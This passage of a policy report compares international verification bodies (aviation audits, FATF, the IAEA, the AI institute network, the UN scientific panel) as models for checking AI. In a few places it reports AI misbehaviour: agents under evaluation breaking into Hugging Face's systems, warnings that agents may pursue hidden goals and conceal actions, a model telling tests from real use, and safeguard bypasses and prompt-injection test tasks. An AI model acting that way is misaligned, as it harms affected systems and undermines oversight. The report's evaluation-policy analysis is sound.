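ICAO's examination is longer. Its auditors worked from a list of 790 questions between 2022 and 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. A country's score is the share of applicable questions that the auditors mark satisfactory. They mark a question unsatisfactory if the government can't produce enough evidence. ICAO reserves its most serious warning, a "significant safety concern", for governments that let the holder of an approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international flights.

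ICAO's secretariat publishes its audit findings but can't ground anyone. Governments decide how to respond, and states with valuable markets impose the penalties. Flight Safety Foundation (2010) reported that the European Union was relying more and more on ICAO's audits when it banned airlines, and that many countries outside Europe then barred the same airlines.

Nobody appears to have published an overall rate of agreement between the two programmes, and their verdicts are hard to compare. In January 2014 the FAA was passing 72 of the 88 countries it had assessed, based on figures in CAPA's *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India's aviation safety oversight* (2014), while ICAO's average score at the end of 2024 was 69%. Part of the gap comes from coverage. The FAA assesses licensing, flight operations and airworthiness, where ICAO's scores average about 76%, and leaves out subjects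 such as accident investigation, where they average 56%. It also rates only countries with airlines that fly to the United States or share flights with American carriers, and those countries probably have better regulators than most.

Thailand satisfied ICAO years before it satisfied the FAA. ICAO issued a warning about Thailand in 2015, and the FAA put it in Category 2 that December. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, when Thailand's score was about 41%. By 2019 the score had reached 65%, above ICAO's target of 60% (AIN, *Thailand's Latest Safety Rating Meets ICAO Target*, 2019). But in February 2019 the FAA found 26 regulations below standard (The Points Guy, *Thai Airlines Won't Be Launching Flights to the US Anytime Soon*). It restored Category 1 only in April 2025, after a new assessment that produced 36 findings for the Thai regulator, CAAT, to correct (CAAT, *Thailand Regains FAA Category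 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*, 2025).

The two verdicts on Thailand differed for more than seven years without contradicting each other. Much of the apparent disagreement between the secretariat and the lead state came from their different thresholds. ICAO had decided that Thailand no longer posed an immediate danger, while the FAA wanted every element up to standard, and a country with a score of 65% still fails about a third of ICAO's own questions.

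The FAA and ICAO agreed on Russia, but the FAA acted sooner. It downgraded Russia in April 2022, after Russia had re-registered hundreds of leased foreign aircraft without their owners' consent, and ICAO issued its own warning about five months later. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still listed Russia in Category 2 three years after the downgrade.

ICAO's secretariat has struggled to keep up with its audit programme. From 2005 to 2010, it carried out about 40 audits a year and required every member to host at least one. In the three years from 2022, it completed 36 full audits and some smaller exercises. At that rate, a full round would take about 16 years. Ten governments asked to postpone, which made planning harder. The programme had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024. It depends on governments, including those of the United States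 and China, to nominate or lend experts, so the secretariat appears to operate under multilateral rules with partly borrowed capacity.

ICAO does, however, assess the lead state. It audited the United States in July 2024, nearly 17 years after an audit in which the country scored 91%. The FAA's programme covers only foreign countries. The FAA can also change its procedure alone. According to Aviation Week's *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program*, in 2022 it started offering informal talks to countries at risk of a downgrade, then suspended the change two years later and proposed a 90-day window for correcting problems instead. Foreign governments could comment on the proposal but not vote on it.

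### Do the audits make flying safer?

*International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence 2013) compared how well countries complied with ICAO standards with their airlines' fatality rates. Countries that complied more had lower fatality rates, whatever their wealth or the size of their aviation industry. This suggests that the audits measure something relevant to safety, though it doesn't prove that they save lives, because a competent government may both comply and have safe airlines for other reasons. Nobody can yet make a similar check on AI evaluations, since there is no long record of AI disasters to compare the scores with.

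Average scores rose from 62% to 69% between 2014 and 2024 across 159 countries. Scores for laws, regulations, organisation, staff qualifications and guidance rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while the score for resolving safety problems rose by only 2. The auditors also noticed that regulators often write their technical guidance to mirror the audit questions, when it should tell inspectors what to check. AI developers who know the test in advance could similarly tailor their work to it.

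ICAO also compared the scores of countries it had audited more than once. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15. ICAO took this as a sign that its programme works. The falls at least show that its staff will give a member a lower score than last time. The rises are weaker evidence, because luck affects any audit score. A country that did unusually badly in one audit will tend to do better in the next, even if nothing has changed.

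Fatal accidents have also become rarer since 1999, but aircraft and navigation technology improved over the same years, and there is no group of unaudited countries to serve as a comparison. An FAA manager quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* thought the American programme had probably done more for international aviation safety than any other, but he was judging his own agency's work. Most countries with flights to the United States have faced both programmes at once, so their effects are very hard to separate.

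### Grades on trafficking

In aviation the lead state applies a common standard, whereas on human trafficking the United States both wrote the standard and applies it. A 2000 US law requires the State Department to grade governments every year, from Tier 1 for those that meet the law's minimum standards to Tier 3 for those that fall short and are making no significant effort to comply. In 2004 the department added a watch list just above Tier 3. The president can withhold some kinds of aid from a Tier 3 government or waive the penalty.

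Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number*, tested whether these grades changed other countries' laws. They found that governments were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the American report included them, as were governments on the watch list. They could make the comparison because coverage grew gradually, from 82 countries in the first report in 2001.

Some of those laws would have passed anyway. Brookings' *Scorecard diplomacy* maps their spread between 2001 and 2014, but in November 2000 the UN had adopted a protocol that also requires its parties to criminalise trafficking. The early American reports covered only countries with evidence of roughly a hundred or more victims, and those governments already had more reason to act. The watch-list result is harder to explain this way, though a government with a falling grade may also have been under pressure from its own citizens.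 Passing a law also doesn't guarantee that fewer people are trafficked.

*The Use of Indicators to Measure Government Responses to Human Trafficking* (Chuang and Gallagher) argues that this kind of unilateral grading can overcome a collective action problem, much as the lead state does in the Kindleberger example.

The same government can also let its other interests influence the grades. Reuters reported in August 2015 that the State Department's trafficking specialists had disagreed with its diplomats about 17 countries that year and prevailed on only three. The department upgraded Malaysia, among others, against the specialists' advice. The US government wanted Malaysia in a Pacific trade agreement, and Congress had just restricted fast-track approval for trade deals with Tier 3 countries. The department denied that politics had influenced the grade. The US Center for AI Standards and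 Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, so its findings on foreign and domestic models could come under similar pressure.

### Peer review and blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works by peer review. Its assessors study a country's rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, then visit the country. They rate how well the rules match the FATF's 40 recommendations and how well the rules work in practice, and the members discuss the report. A country with serious gaps usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees an action plan with it. The FATF keeps a separate blacklist for the worst cases, which in 2025 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

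Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that the FATF's lists work through markets. The FATF can't fine anyone, but banks and investors treat a listing as a sign of risk and may move their money elsewhere. Governments then change their laws to win that money back. This works only if investors believe the assessor and the listed countries are competing for their money.

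In a preliminary conference paper, *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) reported results that cast doubt on the part about markets, in line with some earlier findings. However, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an International Monetary Fund working paper that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF puts a country on the grey list.

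This disagreement matters for Trager's proposal to copy the FATF for AI. If compliance depends on market pressure, a list of countries with weak AI oversight would work only if customers, insurers or chip suppliers acted on it. If governments comply mainly to avoid embarrassment or retaliation by other governments, a list might work without any reaction from business.

Listed countries also differ from unlisted ones before they are listed. They did badly in their reviews, so they have more room to improve. One way around this problem is to compare countries close to a cut-off. For some years after 2010, a country that fell short on ten or more of 16 key recommendations went forward for further review. Countries that fell short on nine were probably much like those that fell short on ten, so a large difference in what the two groups did next would be better evidence that the process works.

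Peer review can favour the reviewers. The FATF's first lists, in 2000 and 2001, named 23 countries and territories, none of which was a member at the time. It has since put members on the grey list, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. International rules can also harm bystanders. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* links the FATF's rules and international bank-safety rules to large banks cutting ties abroad. About a third of trade depends on bank finance, so an honest exporter can lose business because its country looks risky. A cloud company worried about an AI blacklist might likewise drop every customer in a small country to avoid checking them.

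### Independence and performance

In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall uses what he describes as the first quantitative data on the subject and finds that organisations with more policy autonomy, meaning more freedom from governments in what they do, performed better. The theory of delegation worried mainly about slack, but Lall argues that officials who go their own way are a smaller obstacle than governments that use an organisation for narrow national interests.

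Lall's later book covers 54 institutions. It combines performance ratings from six donor evaluators with a survey of senior officials about how much freedom they have in practice. It also compares organisations that do similar work, such as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and its World Food Programme.

Lall attributes an organisation's real autonomy to technically complex work, which governments find hard to supervise, and to alliances with outside groups that will defend it. A strong charter did not guarantee autonomy. AI testing is certainly complex, but the obvious allies include the developers, who have the expertise and the models. A testing body that relied on them for protection against governments might judge their models leniently.

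The statistics leave some doubt about whether autonomy improves performance, because governments may leave an organisation alone when it is already successful. The donors who supplied the ratings are mostly rich countries, and they may give high marks to organisations that share their priorities. Most of the organisations deliver aid, health care or development finance, and few have to accuse a member of breaking a rule. The comparison is between more and less independent international bodies, so it can't show how either kind would compare with a lead state.

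### Giving secrets to an inspectorate

A government that discovers another country's secret weapons site may want to expose it, but doing so could reveal the satellite, the intercepted call or the informant behind the discovery. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that an international body can solve this problem if it can act on the information without spreading it. They tested the idea on the IAEA, which began to accept and protect intelligence from governments more systematically after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991.

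Carnegie and Carson assembled data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and on every known case of nuclear proliferation. After the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Because this compares one secretariat before and after a reform, differences between organisations can't explain the result, but other changes over the same period might. The Cold War had just ended, and every government had seen in Iraq what inspectors could miss, so some of the extra sharing would probably have happened anyway.

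Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* extends the argument to commercially sensitive information, which makes it more useful for AI. The best evidence that a developer has broken a rule might come from a chip supplier or a rival company. Either could be reluctant to share it if that meant disclosing its own customers or methods to several dozen governments.

When an inspectorate protects the secret intelligence it receives, the states that supply it can steer inspections. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country does, and this may direct the agency's attention towards American adversaries such as Iran and away from friendlier countries such as Pakistan. Pakistan is an imperfect comparison because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency has little right to search there. Still, an AI secretariat that gets most of its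 tips from one government would face the same risk. Its members may also be unable to check the evidence, which conflicts with the openness that Buchanan and Keohane ask of a legitimate institution.

A government may also have reasons to stay silent that no filing system can remove. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken the rules by showing how common cheating is and alarming the violator's rivals. Governments that understand this reveal violations selectively. A lead state running an AI inspectorate might therefore keep quiet about a breach, even by an adversary, if it feared that other countries would respond by speeding up their own AI development.

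### When the problem chooses the form

All these studies have to account for the way governments assign tasks. Governments choose a form of organisation that suits the problem, so a plain comparison of results confuses the effect of the form with the effect of the problem. In an invented example, secretariats do better than lead states by ten percentage points on both easy and hard tasks, but governments give secretariats most of the hard tasks because nobody will trust a rival with them.

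| | Easy tasks done well | Hard tasks done well | All tasks done well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariats | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Lead states | 64 of 80 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

A researcher who saw only the last column would put lead states 20 points ahead, although they are worse at both kinds of task. If governments had instead given the easy tasks to secretariats, the last column would have exaggerated the secretariats' advantage.

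Political scientists have debated whether an IMF commitment not to restrict certain currency payments changes how countries behave. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted the commitment mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these countries would probably have behaved that way anyway, and that the commitment itself seemed to make little difference. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had been similar before some of them signed, and again found an effect. The researchers had decades of public data on more than a hundred countries and still disagreed about how much of the compliance was due to selection.

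This problem affects the aviation pair less than the others, because the two graders look at many of the same regulators and use the same standards. The pair's evidence on speed, coverage and thresholds comes from direct observation and would withstand most statistical objections. Carnegie and Carson's main result also holds up fairly well, since the IAEA was a multilateral secretariat throughout. The trafficking and FATF studies are reasonable evidence that public grades can change laws, but each follows countries under a single grader, so they can't show that a different grader would have done worse. The problem affects Lall's finding most, because states choose how much freedom to give each organisation, perhaps partly by how much they care about its work.

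Only Carnegie and Carson studied hidden activity. The other graders mostly assessed whether a government had adequate laws, staff and procedures, which are hard to hide and which a government usually wants to show. Their experience is therefore a decent guide for a body that reviews national AI regulators, but a much poorer one for a body that has to find an undeclared training run.

The members of an AI body could collect better evidence than any of these studies had. They could pick some models at random, have both the secretariat and a lead state's institute test them, and keep each from seeing the other's results until both had reported. If the results differed, the difficulty of the task couldn't explain it, because both would have done the same task.

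## How the AI bodies that exist have worked

In the autumn of 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes, which are national bodies rather than multilateral secretariats, separately gave one model the same set of school maths problems. The American institute scored it at 96.4% and Singapore's at 89.9%. Secrecy and rivalry can't explain the gap, because the three were on good terms, the questions were public and anybody could download the model.

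### Ten members, without China

The three institutes belong to a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the members signed a mission statement at the meeting, which also produced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

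In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has no treaty, and its members' own institutes do the testing.

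China is the most important non-member, since its developers build the strongest models outside the United States. India is not a member either, although the network has tested models in Telugu and Hindi. The members are mostly rich countries friendly with the United States, which probably helped them agree on methods. But it also makes their record a poor guide to how testers would behave if some suspected others of cheating.

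### Three joint tests

The maths scores differed because the institutes' programs extracted the model's final answer in different ways and cut off its reasoning at different lengths. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) explains that staff found these causes by exchanging code and output logs and reading transcripts together. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

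Debugging could not remove another gap between the institutes' scores. The same three institutes gave the model a reading test that included questions with no answer. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American institute's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British institute's. The American and British scores are 9.4 points apart, more than twenty times the margin of error that either institute reported. Those margins presumably covered only chance variation within each institute's method.

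If an agreement had set a limit of 80 on this test, the American institute would have reported a breach and the other two would have cleared the model, even though all three were competent and honest. An agreement would therefore have to specify both the limit and how hard testers must try to bring out a model's best performance. Otherwise, a developer with a choice of testers could pick the one that tries least.

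In February 2025 the network moved on to languages and hacking. Singapore tested two open models in ten languages, with questions on topics such as crime and privacy. An AI model graded the answers, and then speakers of each language at the members' institutes reviewed them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese.

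For the hacking tests, the members agreed on their prompts in advance and used the same British-built program. This saved them much of the work of reconciling logs afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were requests to commit fraud, and others were innocent requests with a hidden instruction to leak private data. Of the two agents tested, one passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, though some failures were technical. Two other models graded the results. They disagreed with human reviewers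 on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient.

The reviewers also disagreed with each other, sometimes about whether a task was harmful at all. For example, they had to decide whether an agent may send somebody's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. A body with many more members who had less in common would probably find such questions harder to settle.

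| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Models and tests | One open model on maths, reading and 14 languages | Two open models in ten languages, one of them also on hacking | Two agents on fraud and data leaks in nine languages; two open models on hacking |
| Other members that ran models | None recorded | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, European Union |
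| Largest reported disagreement | 9.4 points between two institutes | 18.9% between automated and human graders | 41% between automated and human graders |

The British, European and Australian testers began the July hacking tests with identical settings. They also used a version of one benchmark that the US centre had written, although the United States did not take part.

Identical settings make results easier to compare, but the testers then share any flaw in the code, which removes much of the benefit of having several. In the pilot, the three teams noticed their errors because they had started out differently. A future body could let its testers work separately and align their methods only after comparing results.

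None of the joint tests produced a verdict that anyone had reason to contest. The network warned that its February results did not indicate whether a model was fit for release, and Seah and colleagues gave more weight to the lessons about method than to the scores. Exchanging code and logs solved the maths problem, but this would have been much harder if the model had been secret or the testers had been rivals.

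### Who runs the models

Adan and colleagues reviewed the reports of all three exercises and recorded what each institute did. Singapore and Britain led at least part of every exercise and ran models each time. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs in any of them.

For the July exercise, Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, built the tools for them, and reviewed answers in Swahili. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, and reviewers everywhere followed its scoring guides. Swahili was one of the three languages in which the automated graders did worst, and the Kenyan staff, who were best placed to notice the errors, had little control over the grading.

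Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from control over the computing power, model access and money needed to run it. Kenya gained some authority over design between February and July, but the reports record no gain in its control over those resources. The researchers recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

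The reports don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models or preferred other work. Canada is rich, so national income alone does not explain the pattern, and official reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work. Even so, the arrangement partly resembles a hosted secretariat, because all the members discuss the tests but a few governments own the machines. A member without machines has to take the results largely on trust.

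Having several capable members protected the network when its chair became less active. The July exercise went ahead without the United States because Singapore and Britain already had platforms and experienced staff, which is broadly consistent with Keohane's argument.

### What the members agree on

Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise in a search that ran to October 2026. The network's main output since then has been guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement from early 2026, most of which are good laboratory practice. Under these points, evaluators should state what a test is for and describe it well enough for others to repeat. They should decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, the choice behind the 9.4-point gap. They should also report uncertainty, check for errors and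 consider different languages and cultures.

The members finished their first best-practice document around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It covers the choice of benchmarks, comparability, ways to bring out a model's abilities, and record-keeping, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is mainly for outside evaluators, many of them private, and does not set up a procedure for governments to check each other.

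Five questions were still open in February:

- whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to real harm
- what they should test first when time and money are short
- which information they should share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it

Individual institutes have since published answers to three of these. Canada's institute says evaluators should publish as much as they safely can, but hold back details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. France's recommends starting from the decision the test will inform and asking which results would change it. Singapore's discusses how to test complete systems in realistic conditions.

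The first open question is the most serious for verification, because a threshold is hard to defend without such a theory. The eight agreed points also do not cover who should see a result or what should follow from it. The members have made progress on measurement but have hardly begun the steps where their interests are likely to conflict.

### Money, staff and access

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute, which can also call on experts from the nuclear-weapons laboratories and other agencies. Australia committed A$29.9 million to an institute that was due to open in early 2026. The figures cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable, but Britain clearly has the largest dedicated operation of the three.

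In late 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute has since tested a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report reassuring results, though the model could tell their tests from real use when asked. They could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models they tested, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Developers decide how much to reveal, so even a well-funded institute can't promise to examine every company equally closely.

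Australia had no national institute when it joined the July 2025 exercise. Its government brought in researchers from the national science agency, a university, two companies and a non-profit institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. Adan and colleagues estimate that 14 of the report's authors came from the Australian team and 11 from the British one. A government can evidently assemble the skills for a well-defined test of open models quite quickly, but only a developer can grant access to its unreleased models.

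Most of the companies Britain tests are American, so it has less reason than the US government to promote them. It also has more money for testing than any smaller member is likely to have. This makes it a plausible host for shared work, as long as American companies remain willing to give it access and the US government lets them.

### Two scientific assessments

Governments have also set up two bodies to summarise the science of AI, one with a secretariat in Britain and the other at the UN. Both work from existing research and neither tests models, so comparing them is more informative about how to organise experts than about how to inspect a developer.

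Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the European Union. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Britain set the procedures; 30 countries, the EU and the UN had representatives on an advisory panel | The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist and the General Assembly appointed 40 experts |
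| Control of the text | The chair | The panel, with no UN review or approval |
| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute | The UN's digital technology office, with staff from two UN agencies |
| Funding | British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military |
| First publication | Interim report after six months | Preliminary report after ten months |

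The British-hosted report reached first publication slightly faster than the UN panel's. Its interim version came out in May 2024 and the full version in January 2025. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had its members in place by February 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also showed that a UN body can comment on a serious incident within a few months. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 21 September, the panel released a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In it, the panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own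 and conceal what they do.

The British-hosted report covers a narrower subject than the UN panel, in more depth. About 100 experts contributed to its first full edition, which dealt with the risks of one kind of AI. The UN panel has 40 members for seven broad domains, including health, the economy, human rights and security. Neither has a secure source of confidential information. The early British-hosted editions relied on published material and had no procedure for using classified or company data. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN panel relied heavily on evidence from developers, even though it warned about developers assessing their own systems.

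The UN panel has the better claim to being inclusive. Its members come from all the UN's regions, and its first co-chairs are from Canada and the Philippines. The British-hosted process represented mostly rich countries, though it included China, which is not in the testing network.

The British-hosted report was more open about disagreement in at least one case: it printed an objection from Ireland's representative, who thought the interim version too negative. The UN panel's preliminary report notes that no member endorses every point, but Tucker and colleagues complain that it does not show where the members differ. They also object that the panel named its funders without giving amounts or conditions and did not publish declarations of its members' interests. They stress that none of this is evidence of improper influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body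 that proposed the panel.

Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings. According to the September release, the findings are not subject to UN approval and the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. But the secretariat belongs to a UN office that has its own policies, and governments choose the panel's members.

Much of the public reception was friendly. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, welcomed the UN report as a shared foundation for all 193 member states. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed the co-chairs' warnings without criticism in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The US government, however, declined to back the 2026 edition of the British-hosted report and voted against appointing the UN panel's members, so neither form of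 organisation had its support.

*The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the UN panel found that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel itself cannot provide stronger assurance.

### The case for two tracks

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper published a year before the UN panel existed, argued that no single institution could be fast, expert and politically accepted at once. It recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one with governments closely involved, as they are in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. There, 195 governments must approve summaries line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. Independent scientists would write the other, an annual report on the risks of advanced AI,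 which an institution outside the UN would host permanently.

Two reports now exist, but the UN chose a different model from the one Pouget and colleagues preferred for it. Its panel is closer to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose findings do not need government approval. Pouget and colleagues thought that approach would suit AI less well, because the science changes faster and more money and power are at stake.

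The UN panel's speed does not refute their argument, since they expected delays when governments take part in drafting. It does suggest that a multilateral secretariat can be fast when governments leave the drafting to experts.

Pouget and colleagues also feared that a purely scientific UN report would dilute the discussion of AI risks, but that has not happened so far. Tucker and colleagues instead complain that the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and gave less attention to the harms of existing systems.

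Their concern about political support is harder to dismiss, because governments may be less likely to ignore a report they helped to write. The UN panel gave up that advantage. Whether this matters will become clearer only when acting on a finding would be expensive. The coordination they wanted between the two reports has also been slow to develop. In July 2026 Finlay wrote that the main international assessments, including the British-funded one, had been carried out largely in isolation.

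The comparison cannot show how much the choice of secretariat mattered, because there is only one body of each kind and the same scientist helped lead both. Yoshua Bengio chaired the British-hosted report and is one of the UN panel's two co-chairs. The UN panel could also draw on two editions of the earlier report, so some of its speed may have come from work that Britain had already paid for.

The September brief covers the kind of subject that Pouget and colleagues reserved for a separate body. This weakens the argument that the UN can't handle advanced AI. A better reason now to keep both reports is that one could continue if the other's host lost its funding or its freedom to publish.

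### American tests of Chinese models

The United States has been more willing to test models alone. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also measured how often the models repeated what it considered misleading Chinese government narratives.

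Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the centre, cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected that the evaluation had found no back door or stolen data and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat. The centre also ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, while most of the American models were commercial services whose developers may add protections around the model. The difference in safeguards was probably real, but the comparison may have exaggerated it.

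Bias can enter through the choice of tests even if every score is accurate. A multilateral board might well have included the hacking and safeguard tests, but it would have struggled to agree to test for the Chinese government's narratives and no other government's. The worked example of biased testers covered only two kinds of error, false accusations and missed violations, so it did not account for bias in the choice of tests.

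DeepSeek publishes its weights, however, so a sceptical government with enough computing power could download the models and repeat most of the American centre's tests rather than take its word for the results. The tester's motives matter much less when others can repeat the tests. Outsiders can't check the leading American models this way, because their developers keep the weights secret and can refuse access to the service. The United States can therefore examine China's open models far more thoroughly than China can examine the best closed American ones.

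### The June 2026 suspension

The US government used lead-state power much more forcefully on 12 June 2026, when it ordered the suspension of two Anthropic models. The order followed a report from what the government called a trusted partner, later identified as Amazon, that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5 and obtain the abilities of the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

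An evaluator could have checked Anthropic's reply by trying the same methods on several companies' models. Instead, the government and the company negotiated over risks they did not disclose. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

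No existing multilateral body could have acted so fast, which was an advantage if the danger was as serious as the government believed. But the quick reversal could mean either that Anthropic fixed a dangerous fault within 18 days or that the government overreacted to a weakness common across the industry. Without published evidence, other countries can't tell which, so they can't judge whether to trust the next such order.

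Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the US Defense Department over military uses of its models, which gave observers some reason to doubt the government's motives. Lutnick announced the approval of Fable 5 as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI, which mixed the roles of evaluator and promoter.

Tucker and colleagues criticise the suspension because officials imposed and reversed it at their own discretion, with no process set out in law. A statute could require the government to state its evidence, hear the developer and review the order by a fixed date. A lead state could adopt those safeguards without an international body, and they would make its decisions easier for foreigners to accept.

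Protecting foreign testers' access to American models does require an international agreement. The order's ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, on its face, the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, regardless of which models Anthropic had agreed to show them. An international body that tests American models, or relies on Britain to do so, would need the US government to promise that export controls will not block its testers' access when a model is under suspicion.

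## Technical trials and what they change

A government can break a promise to admit foreign testers, so engineers are developing ways to check compliance with AI rules without relying as much on good faith. If these methods worked well enough, it might hardly matter who ran the checks.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* offers a deliberately hard case for testing that idea, in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and ban undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size. Each government then needs believable evidence about the other's data centres but wants to reveal as little as possible about its own.

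### Declared and undeclared sites

In the six-layer scheme that Baker and colleagues published in 2025, organisations with large computing sites first declare where their AI chips are and what they use them for. The verifier then checks that these declarations are correct and leave out no large computation or site. The scheme covers work on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months, so it could miss smaller projects.

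Three of the six layers are technical (chip features, network taps and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence). Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to verify compliance on its own, so using several would provide backup if one failed. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts but left the engineering to others.

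A government that plans to cheat will probably do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors would catch 95% of secret training runs at declared sites but only 40% at hidden sites. The government would build a hidden site, so the real detection rate would be 40%, and better meters at the declared sites wouldn't raise it.

The search for hidden sites relies mostly on satellite images, chip sales records, signs of heavy electricity use and informers. A few governments and companies hold much of that information. Unless its members agreed to keep a common register of chips, a secretariat would need help from those governments and companies, as the IAEA needed American satellite photographs in North Korea.

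*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes. Krawec rates how feasible each equivalent would be, but these ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the study did not trial any of the AI versions. A public database of news, research papers, leaks and shipping records is rated highly feasible, because anybody could set one up without permission. Voluntary reporting by developers is rated medium. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre is rated low, because it needs a central body with the power to demand it.

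In the US-China case, the inventory would be the most useful of the three, but it is the only one that can't be done before the institution exists. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight, so voluntary reports are a poor substitute.

### Listening to the power supply

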